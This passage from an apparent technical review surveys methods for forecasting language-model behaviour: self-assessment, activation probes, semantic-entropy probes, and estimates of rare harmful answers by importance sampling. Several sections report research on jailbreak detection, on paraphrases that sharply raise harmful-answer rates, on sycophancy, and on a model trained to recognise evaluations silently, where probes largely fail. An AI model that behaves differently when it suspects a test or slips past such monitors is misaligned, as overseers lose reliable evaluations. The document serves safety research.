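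The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train six models to make this choice better. Each model first attempted every training question five times. A mathematics question was labelled solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. The reward was 1 for a decision that matched this label and −1 for any other.

They scored the decisions by *macro F1*. The F1 score for "solve" combines the share of "solve" decisions that were correct with the share of solvable questions that received one. Macro F1 averages this with the equivalent score for the other decision, so a model that always makes the same decision scores poorly. A model that can solve 80% of the questions and offers to solve them all is right 80% of the time but has a macro F1 of only 0.44. The table shows the results for three of the models.

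| Model | Mathematics: before | Mathematics: after | Science: before | Science: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The trained models wrote a short analysis before deciding (about 150 tokens per question in one test), which might have let them start solving the problem. A version that gave its decision first performed similarly, so the forecasts do not seem to depend on starting to solve the problem first.

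The training method matters because the same model makes the forecast and solves the problem. Training the models simply to output the correct label left them with about a third of their original performance in mathematics and a fifth in science, whereas reinforcement learning left performance almost unchanged. A model damaged by training could appear to have become overconfident when in fact it had lost the ability it was forecasting.

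The improvement in forecasting partly carried over to other subjects. After training on mathematics alone, the smaller Qwen3 model's macro F1 on the programming problems rose from 0.36 to 0.64. But it still offered to solve 83% of them, well above its single-attempt success rate. Transfer to science was weaker, and the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 0.51.

### Whether the forecast is about this model or any model

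A model that forecasts its own success may only have learned which problems are hard for language models in general. To check this, the researchers ran a similar but separate model, OLMoE, 32 times on each programming problem. They then passed on the problems that OLMoE solved least often, matching the number that the trained model passed on. The trained Qwen models beat this rule by 0.05 to 0.06 in macro F1, although they were given only the text of each problem. Their decisions also tracked their own success rates more closely than OLMoE's.

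The models' own forecasts were slightly more accurate than predictions from OLMoE's results, with a macro F1 of 0.57 to 0.64 compared with 0.52 to 0.58. The models had therefore learned some information specific to their own behaviour. A similar model's results can still provide a useful first guess about which problems will be hard, though getting them requires running that model.

A forecaster trained for one model can be biased when it is used for another in the same family. The forecaster trained for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, when used for the 1.7-billion-parameter version, accepted a share of problems 11 percentage points higher than the share the small model could solve. With the small model's own forecaster, the difference was 0.3 points. A developer who replaces a model should therefore not assume that the old forecaster will be accurate for the new one.

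Another test measured how much the forecasts depend on recognising the source of a question. The mathematics questions came from three benchmarks, ranging from school problems to a competition for strong students. The researchers shuffled each model's decisions among the questions within each benchmark. This kept the number of accepted questions per benchmark the same but removed any information about individual questions. Macro F1 fell by only 3 to 10 points, so most of the score came from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones, and a smaller part came from distinguishing questions within a benchmark.

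Even so, the forecasts were good enough to save money. When they determined which mathematics questions a 4-billion-parameter model passed to a 235-billion-parameter model, the two together reached 80% accuracy, compared with 72% when the same number of questions were chosen at random. The large model reached 86% on its own.

### Why a forecast of 50% is ambiguous

Most of these predictors learn whether a model tends to succeed on a kind of question, not whether its behaviour on a particular question is stable. If a predictor gives the model a 50% chance of solving each of two algebra problems, the model may solve each one half the time, or it may always solve one and never the other, and the predictor cannot distinguish the two problems.

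| | The model solves each half the time | The model always solves one and never the other |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates on the two problems | 50% and 50% | 100% and 0% |
| Assessor's forecast for each | 50% | 50% |
| Average Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance that two runs on one problem disagree | 50% | 0% |

The forecasts are calibrated in both cases, and the Brier score cannot separate them. If *p* is the true success rate on an input and *f* the forecast, the expected score is

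p(1 − p) + (p − f)².

The first term comes from randomness in the model and the second from the assessor's error, so a better assessor can reduce only the second term. The terms are 0.25 and 0 in the first case, and 0 and 0.25 in the second case. A developer with only one result per question sees the same total in both cases.

Labels based on repeated runs can hide the difference too. In the self-assessment study, a mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right. A question that the model solves 20% of the time has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of being labelled solvable, and one that it solves half the time has a 97% chance. Training on these labels therefore teaches a model to accept many questions on which its answers vary.

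To detect instability, a developer can instead run the model twice on each training question and train the assessor to predict whether the outcomes will differ. For the two algebra problems, a perfect assessor of this kind would forecast a 50% chance of disagreement for the first and 0% for the second, even if it could not tell which problem the model would solve. This method doubles the number of runs needed for training, but still doesn't require running the model on new inputs. It is uncertain how well the text can support such forecasts, and Larsen's surface features predicted unstable refusals only moderately well.

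## Predicting behaviour from a model's internal activations

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a language model's activations, in this case a property of an answer that the model has not started to write. Once the model has processed a request, its activations contain results of its computation that an assessor working only from the text can't use. The model has to produce these activations anyway in order to answer, so obtaining them takes no extra computation.

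Predicting a model's behaviour from its activations works only if the activations already contain information about what the model will do, a simple classifier can extract that information, and the classifier still works on inputs unlike its training data.

### Training a probe

To forecast refusals, a developer can run a few thousand requests through the model, label each answer as a refusal or not, and store the activations at the last token of each prompt. The model computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole request.

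The activations at one layer form a list of numbers *h*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))).

With three activations of 0.5, −1 and 2, weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.8, and *b* = 0, the total is 1.6 and the probability is 0.83. Real probes use many more activations. Training adjusts the weights to fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from memorising the examples. The developer then tests the probe on requests that were not used in training.

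A simpler kind of probe takes the average activations for refused requests and subtracts the average for the others. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores a new request by how far its activations lie along it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared both kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. The best layer and the best way to combine the activations of several tokens differed between behaviours, so a developer has to search for both for each behaviour.

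Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use probes commercially as a low-compute first check for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent research. But recognising a jailbreak attempt is a different task from predicting whether it will succeed.

### What the activations contain before the first token

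In exact arithmetic, the activations for the whole prompt determine the probability of every possible answer, but so does the prompt's text, given the model. A forecast from the activations saves work only if the network has largely determined the outcome before it starts writing. The activations cannot contain information about the random sampling of later tokens, which limits the AUROC of any probe that runs before the answer begins.

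In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B explain its reasoning before choosing an answer. When asked whether osteoclasts deposit bone or resorb it, the model wrote that they break down bone, and then chose the second option. A probe on the 18th of the model's 32 layers predicted the model's choices from the last token of the prompt. It did better than guessing on all eight sets of multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy varied widely between them.

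They therefore used a forecast only when the probe was confident. On a separate set of examples, they found the lowest confidence threshold above which at least 90% of the probe's forecasts were right. Below the threshold, the model wrote its answer as usual. Across 27 datasets, which also covered tasks such as sentiment and toxicity, this method reduced the computation needed to run the model by 65% on average. Accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points in the worst case and rose slightly on average. The probe tended to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model would have got wrong, so a mistaken forecast was sometimes the correct answer.

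Many of these tasks need little reasoning. A model can probably tell that a review is negative as soon as it has read it, and the explanation it then writes does not change its verdict. High savings on such tasks do not show that the outcome of a long calculation is present at the start.

The probes could also forecast some behaviours other than the choice of answer. On WildJailbreak, a mix of malicious and harmless requests, they confidently forecast whether the model would refuse for 83% of inputs. On two datasets of questions that might have no answer, they confidently forecast whether the model would decline to answer for 44% and 15% of inputs. Over 90% of the confident forecasts were right on each of the three datasets.

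Format errors were harder to predict. When the model had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, the probes were confident on as few as 8% of the inputs in two datasets and on none in a third. Their accuracy was as low as 84%, below the 90% target. The threshold came from measured accuracy without allowing for sampling error, so it has no strict conformal guarantee. Forecasts of whether the model would be confident in its answer covered only about 4% of inputs.

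A developer looking for unpredictable inputs may care most about those on which the probe has low confidence. But low confidence shows only that this probe could not predict the behaviour, and a better probe might predict it.

The later version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, focuses more on safety. It reports that a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. The system's value also depends on how many harmless requests it blocks.

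Ashok and May found that forecasts were worse for inputs that led to longer answers, although the correlation was weak, at about −0.06. Forecasts of whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong were close to random. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't detect an error if the model doesn't contain the information needed to recognise it.

### How far ahead the activations reach

How much of its answer a model determines in advance seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied this in models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3. They compressed the activations into a limited set of codes and measured the *mutual information* between codes, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other.

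When the model generated sentences from an artificial grammar, its activations before the first output token gave information about its later choices, but the amount had fallen to about a fifth by the tenth token. The amount stayed high when the model had to find a path through a network of numbered points. On short paths, the activations gave more information about the second intermediate point than the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

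The team used the same task to test whether the activations contain information about answers the model does not give. If they do, a probe might help detect in advance that the model could give either of two answers. Each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy. In the puzzles the model solved, the activations carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy when paths had four points, but only 1.45 times as much when they had six. The model solved 92% of the four-point puzzles and 60% of the six-point ones.

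This does not show that the model considered both routes. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes several ways such a signal can arise: the activations may encode how the points are connected, the model may have computed where each route leads, or the decoder that reads the activations may have learned to reconstruct the route itself. The measurement also averages over many puzzles, so it can't identify a particular prompt whose outcome is undecided.

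A probe with a high detection rate may still detect failures only after they have begun, which leaves no time to act. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes that run at every token and are meant to warn that a model is about to start repeating itself in a loop. On a Mistral model, the probes detected 99% of the loops, but the typical first alarm came after the loop had started. On Llama and Apertus models, they warned in advance of more than half the loops in the main test. In another test, the early-warning rate was 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral, although the probes still raised an alarm on almost every looping answer.

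### Reading difficulty and success

Ashok and May could not forecast wrong answers, but Lugoloobi and colleagues could do so for mathematics problems. One reason may be that those problems vary widely in difficulty, so a probe can do well by separating easy ones from hard ones.

They first trained probes to rank about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a competition for secondary-school students, either by how hard the students had found them or by the model's own success rate. The table gives the rank correlation between the probe's order and the true order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. It also gives results for a classifier that uses only the frequencies of words in the problem.

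| | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty: probe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty: words only | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate: probe | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate: words only | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Across all the models, the correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Part of this gap comes from how success rate was measured. GPT-OSS had only five runs per problem, so its measured success rate can take just six values, and a strong model gets the top value on many problems, which leaves few differences to rank. Measurement can't explain the whole gap, because the Qwen models had 50 runs per problem and their correlations still reached only 0.64.

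Probes trained on the model's own results were better than human difficulty scores at predicting whether the majority of five answers would be right. This held at every level of reasoning, so the probes were detecting more than how difficult the questions are for humans.

### Why longer reasoning seems to weaken the probes

As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the average AUROC of the linear probes over three benchmarks fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network with one hidden layer, which can pick up nonlinear patterns, reached 0.76 at the highest reasoning level. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the information is still present but that a linear probe can no longer fully read it.

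The results for each benchmark suggest another explanation.

| Benchmark | Linear probe, low reasoning | Linear probe, high reasoning | Nonlinear probe, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| AIME 2025 (a harder competition) | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and at the highest level of reasoning the model got 28 of them right. The AIME AUROC therefore depends entirely on where the probe ranks the two failures. The nonlinear probe's recovery comes entirely from these two problems, since it did worse than the linear probe on the other two benchmarks. AIME also accounts for about four-fifths of the fall in the linear probe's average.

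On GSM8K, the linear probe's score may have fallen because there were too few failures to learn from. The model's error rate there dropped from 10% to under 6% as reasoning increased. A linear probe trained instead on MATH, which has more failures, and tested on GSM8K scored 0.71, 0.73 and 0.69 at the three levels of reasoning. If longer reasoning had removed the information from the activations, this probe's score should have fallen too.

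On the AMC problems, which are not part of the average, the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69. A small test set can't explain this fall, because there were 2,975 test problems and the model still failed several hundred of them at the highest level. The classifier that uses only word frequencies also dropped, from 0.69 to 0.63, so the cause can't lie only in the activations. The training set had just 640 problems, with roughly 250 failures at the low level and 100 at the high one, so scarce training data could again be responsible.

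Randomness could also contribute. If the outcome of a long chain of reasoning depends more on which tokens the model happens to sample than the outcome of a short one does, no probe could predict it as accurately. Five runs per problem are too few to test this. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to train probes on the same number of failures at each level and run every test problem enough times to calculate the highest AUROC any forecast could reach.

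Despite these uncertainties, using the probes to choose a model for each problem already saves money, though better forecasts would save more. On MATH, the probes' choices gave 92.1% accuracy for $12.56, while perfect forecasts would have given 95.7% for $6.44.

### Reading uncertainty

*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) examined whether uncertainty can be detected from how an answer forms across a model's layers. The study covered five models and 11 datasets, using a tool that converts the activations at each layer into token probabilities. The probability of the model's final choice followed much the same course whether that choice was right or wrong, rising suddenly at similar layers. A simple rule based on when the model settles on an answer would therefore miss most errors. The paper also found some evidence that more capable models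 process uncertain answers differently.

A trained probe can use far more of the information in a model's activations than the probability of one token captures. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to estimate semantic entropy from activations. Training requires several sampled answers to each question to calculate its semantic entropy, but the trained probe needs none for a new question. The probes could estimate semantic entropy from the activations at the last token of the question, even for long answers by Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

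Of the probes described here, those that estimate semantic entropy come closest to detecting unpredictable inputs directly. Unlike a forecast of success, their estimates could in principle distinguish a problem that the model solves half the time from one with a fixed outcome. But they would still miss rare outcomes and consistent errors, as semantic entropy itself does.

Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, adapted semantic entropy probes to harmful requests. They trained a nonlinear probe on entropy scores weighted by the safety of the answers, using 9,697 harmful and 7,000 benign prompts for Llama 3.2 3B. A probe can score well on such a mix by recognising dangerous subjects. To find requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes grants, it has to rank the harmful prompts against one another.

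If a forecast before the first token is too uncertain, a system can check again while the model reasons. *U-Space* (2026) estimates four kinds of uncertainty, including ambiguity, at every token of the reasoning and at the marker that ends it. An estimate at the end can reflect choices the model made while reasoning, but by then the system has already used the compute for that reasoning.

### Transfer to new kinds of input

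Developers can train a probe only on inputs already collected, but the most troublesome inputs after release may be unlike any of them. Ashok and May tested probes on unfamiliar data by training them on all but one of the datasets for a task and using them on the one left out. The savings averaged 81%, more than before, but accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The probes were therefore confident more often on unfamiliar data and made more mistakes that reduced accuracy.

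*No Answer Needed* reports that probes trained on general trivia could predict whether a model would answer a factual question correctly, in three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also worked on various other sets of knowledge questions, and their predictions were better than the models' own stated confidence. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the same probes did much worse on school mathematics, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.7.

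Even within mathematics, probes can be much worse at predicting success when their training problems come from a different source. The table shows how well probes from Lugoloobi and colleagues' study forecast success on MATH, by the source of their training problems.

| Model | Trained on MATH | Trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 0.74 | 0.59 |
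| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.86 | 0.66 |

The model fails on few of the easier GSM8K problems, and those failures may have different causes from failures on harder problems. A probe trained only on easy examples will therefore probably be less reliable on hard inputs, where forecasts are most needed.

A probe can also learn the wrong property. Bajwa and Poesio cite a 2025 study by Levinstein and Herrmann, which found that probes trained to detect true statements fail on negated ones. A probe might learn whether words such as "Paris" and "France" belong together, and then score "Paris is not in France" as true. Testing it on more statements without negation would not reveal the mistake, because in those statements the words belong together when the statement is true.

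Developers can reduce this risk by including examples in which one property appears without the other. Bajwa and Poesio trained a probe for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, on data in which 29% of the non-sycophantic replies also agreed with the user, because the user was right. A probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify those replies. Developers can use this method only for confusions that someone has anticipated.

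### A test with known answers

Models sometimes recognise that a prompt is a test, and they may then behave differently than they would with real users. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (November 2026) studied whether probes can detect this recognition. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign gave them a label for each prompt.

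They built their detectors on the original model, which had not learned to use the sign, and applied them to the trained copy. They tested ten linear probes and two other methods. The Jacobian Lens converts activations into word probabilities, using average slopes in place of the remaining layers. The researchers measured how much of the probability went to words about evaluation. An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the AUROC just before the model began to reason.

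| Method | WildChat (real conversations) | BBH (reasoning problems) | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe from contrasting prompts | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Activation oracle | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The best linear probe, trained on reasoning in which the original model mentioned being tested, did no better than guessing on two of the four sets. The probe in the second row, built from pairs of prompts that described the user as either real or an evaluator, scored 0.93 on BBH. But every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. A developer who tested only on BBH would have overestimated the probe. The medians are also somewhat inflated, because each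 method's row shows a version chosen from several.

The sign appeared consistently when the researchers repeated a prompt, so randomness in the model does not explain the low scores. The training may have changed the activations so that detectors built on the original model no longer fit them. The sign also correlated more with the format of test questions than with suspicion about the user's intentions, so it may not indicate exactly what the detectors were built to find. Detectors that had worked on the original model's data were unreliable after further training, which matters because developers often retrain their models.

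### Predicting from the mechanism

A probe finds a pattern that goes along with a behaviour but may not help cause it. If researchers could identify the internal steps that do cause the behaviour, a forecast based on those steps should hold up better when the inputs change. When a model adds two numbers, for instance, one such step is tracking whether to carry a one. Researchers can look for the activations that represent the carry by replacing candidate activations with those from another sum and checking whether the answer changes to match the other sum's carry.

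*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on symbol manipulation, fact retrieval and instruction following. One of its two methods reads the values of the causal variables to predict whether the model's answer will be right. Both methods did well on familiar kinds of input, and on unfamiliar ones they did better than methods that ignored causes.

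This is the best evidence so far that understanding a mechanism helps predict failures on new inputs. The errors were on tasks the researchers had already analysed, so it does not show that they could foresee a kind of behaviour nobody had looked for. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that finding such mechanisms takes a lot of manual work, which a developer would have to repeat for each task.

Long reasoning makes the approach even harder. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) argue in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* that methods for explaining a single token do not naturally extend to thousands of tokens, and that a model's written reasoning often does not faithfully describe how it reached its answer. They propose skipping the explanation and training a separate forecaster to predict the model's future behaviour directly from one reasoning trace. This avoids the manual work,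 but a forecaster trained on examples may again learn patterns that do not carry over to new inputs.

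## Behaviour that is rare on every input

A predictor can flag an input only if something sets that input apart. Some failures have a small chance of occurring on almost any input, so no single input stands out. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in a million runs. The entropy of the outcome is then about 0.00002 bits, so any score based on it would treat the request as settled. The request can also be far from a decision boundary, because a refusal is by far the most likely outcome for it and for similar requests. Yet if users send a million such requests, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

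1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 = 63%.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If each message carried a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful answer, the service would produce about 2,500 harmful answers a day. A tester repeating a single request with that risk would need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

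### How often, and on which inputs

A deployed model's failure rate is the average of its failure probabilities over all the inputs it receives. A rate of one in a million could mean that one input in a million always triggers the failure, in which case a developer who finds that input can block it. The same rate could also mean that every input triggers the failure once in a million runs. Blocking particular inputs would not help then, so the developer has to change the model, check its answers or accept the rate.

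Estimating how often a behaviour will occur is a different task from finding the inputs that cause it. Finding an input that makes a model fail does not show how often the failure occurs, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. It is also possible to estimate the rate without being able to find such an input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of SHA-256, a hash function that turns any text into a string of seemingly random digits. No computer can feasibly find a text that produces one particular string, but anyone can estimate that string's probability as about 1 in 2^256 by treating the output as random.

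Wu and Hilton gave an early general statement of the estimation problem for language models. The task is to estimate how often a precisely defined behaviour occurs on a given distribution of inputs, when its probability is too small for random sampling to measure. They fed random strings of tokens to three small transformers with one to four layers and used greedy decoding, so only the inputs were random. They tested methods for estimating how often a model would output a given token, and gave each method a budget equivalent to only 65,536 runs. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion runs, lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

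One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the token and corrected the count to account for the search. Another group recorded the model's activations or token scores on ordinary inputs, fitted a distribution to them, and extrapolated to the values that would produce the token. Both did better than random sampling, and the search methods did best. But a search that finds no such input gives an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this is common for the rarest tokens.

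Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depends on how heavily overestimates and underestimates are penalized. When the two counted about equally, their activation-based method beat the strongest alternative on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, an activation method from Wu and Hilton could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure might prefer that bias.

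### Sampling from a model that fails more often

For a fixed input, the chance lies in the sampling of the answer. *Importance sampling*, a long-established method in fields such as finance and manufacturing, draws answers from a variant of the model in which the rare outcome is commoner, then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer *x*, and q(x) the probability that the variant gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. With *k* answers from the variant, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is

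(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x) / q(x) over the k answers.

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the answer's *weight*. Suppose that the original model gives harmful answers with a total probability of 0.0001, and that the variant makes each of them 2,000 times as likely, for a total of 20%. About 100 of 500 answers from the variant will then be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000, and the estimate is

100 / (500 × 2,000) = 0.0001.

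If the tester instead drew 500 answers from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer at all.

The estimate is correct on average for any variant that can produce every harmful answer the original can, but a poor variant still makes single estimates unreliable. Suppose the model can do harm by revealing a password, with probability 0.00006, or by deleting a file, with probability 0.00004, and the variant makes only the password leak more likely. In 98% of tests with 500 answers, no deletion appears and the estimate is about 0.00006, below the true value of 0.0001. In the other 2%, a deletion appears with a weight of 1, and the estimate exceeds 0.002, more than 20 times the true value.

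Long answers make this problem worse, because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the original model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the variant does, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. Yang and colleagues therefore look for variants that make the rare event more likely while keeping the weights stable. They tested more than 300 events with independently established probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

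For one set of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the work of preparing the variant. The estimates were still rough. On the smaller model, with 128 answers per estimate and events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of 16 of the true probability. That is enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion event from a one-in-a-million one. Most harmful behaviour is harder to define than these events, which Yang and colleagues chose so that they could check the estimates.

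### What 10,000 runs of the same request show

Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied importance sampling to harmful answers from chat models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026, presented at ICML). They first used plain sampling to measure how often such answers occur, putting 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection to five open-weight models without any jailbreak. Each model answered each request once by greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1, and another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

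| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one greedy run | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would make the last four models look almost equally safe. The number of runs can also change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but after 1,000 runs per request it had given harmful answers to more requests than Qwen had.

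With so many runs, even rare mistakes by the judge could account for some of the flagged requests, but the figure for Olmo limits how many. If the judge made random mistakes at the same rate for every model, that rate could be at most about 1 in 50,000, because a higher rate would have flagged more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests. Such mistakes therefore can't explain most of the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B, but they could explain much of the figure for Phi-4.

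Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the rates of rare behaviours with 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. They drew 1,000 answers per request from a variant of each model, and the estimates mostly agreed with the rates from 10,000 ordinary runs. For a probability of around 0.0001, 500 answers were enough. The method also worked for flattering agreement and invented facts, on 20 leading but harmless questions for each. The reduction in answers was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

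The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. If the probability of a harmful answer is 0.0001, 10,000 ordinary runs contain one on average, but 37% of such sets of runs contain none. Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful answer out of the comparison. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, and they tested it only on single questions to models that do not reason at length. It can extend to reasoning models in principle, but stable weights would be harder to achieve over a reasoning trace of thousands of tokens.

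Liu and colleagues avoid such weights by sampling only from the original model. Their method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to give more of the samples to the partial answers that seem most likely to turn harmful. Suppose 2 of 100 partial answers look risky. The method copies these until there are 50 and cuts the other 98 down to 50. Each risky copy now stands for 0.02/50, or 0.0004, of the total probability. If 5 of the copies end in harm and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. The method groups partial answers by the model's activations at first, and by a harmfulness score later, to judge which ones look risky.

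On selected requests to Llama 3.1 8B in three categories of harm, this method's average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. But these outcomes were not very rare. With the same number of answers (1,024), plain sampling would have found about 27, 39 and 3 harmful ones in the three categories, so the test is weak evidence about one-in-a-million events. In a separate test, a 33-million-parameter story-writing model produced toxic text about once in 80,000 runs. The best version of the method needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, while a version guided only by the harmfulness score needed more than twice as many.

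Sampling from the original model also helps when a developer changes the definition of harm. An importance-sampling variant targets one kind of answer and may almost never produce a kind that the new definition adds. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story and reused the old samples, the importance-sampling estimates were off by 58% at the lowest threshold. Estimates from their own method were off by 1% to 14%.

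### Harmless rewrites that change the rate

Estimating the probability of a harmful answer for each request also helps locate risky inputs. If that probability is 10⁻⁷ for one request and 10⁻³ for another, a hundred runs of each will probably produce no harmful answers, but importance sampling can distinguish the two. Angell and colleagues used it to study the effect of rewording requests at probabilities too small for ordinary repeated tests to measure. They had the language model Grok-3 reword each of 309 requests 25 times, with none of the rewordings meant to trick the model.

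The rewrites changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. The table compares one request, which asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, with the riskiest of its 25 rewrites for each model.

| Model | Original request | Riskiest rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02% | 45% |

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so Angell and colleagues reran 100 of the requests with ordinary sampling, 100 times each. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their riskiest rewrites. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5. A behaviour that looks rare on every tested input may therefore be common on a close paraphrase of one of them.

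### Extrapolating to queries that nobody has tested

Users will send far more queries than any test set contains, and some will be riskier than every tested one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, forecast how risky the worst of these queries will be. They start from each tested query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour. This probability is useful even if no tested query has yet produced the behaviour.

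The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

score = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as *p* rises. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test set and fits a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score that only one query in 10,000, or one in a million, should exceed.

A straight line in these terms means that −ln *p* for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has probability 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has probability 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so it is forecast to shrink by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries.

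| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.003% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.04% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | forecast |

The same line gives the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen level. It also helps to estimate the *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once:

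1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

This can be close to 1 even when every single probability is small.

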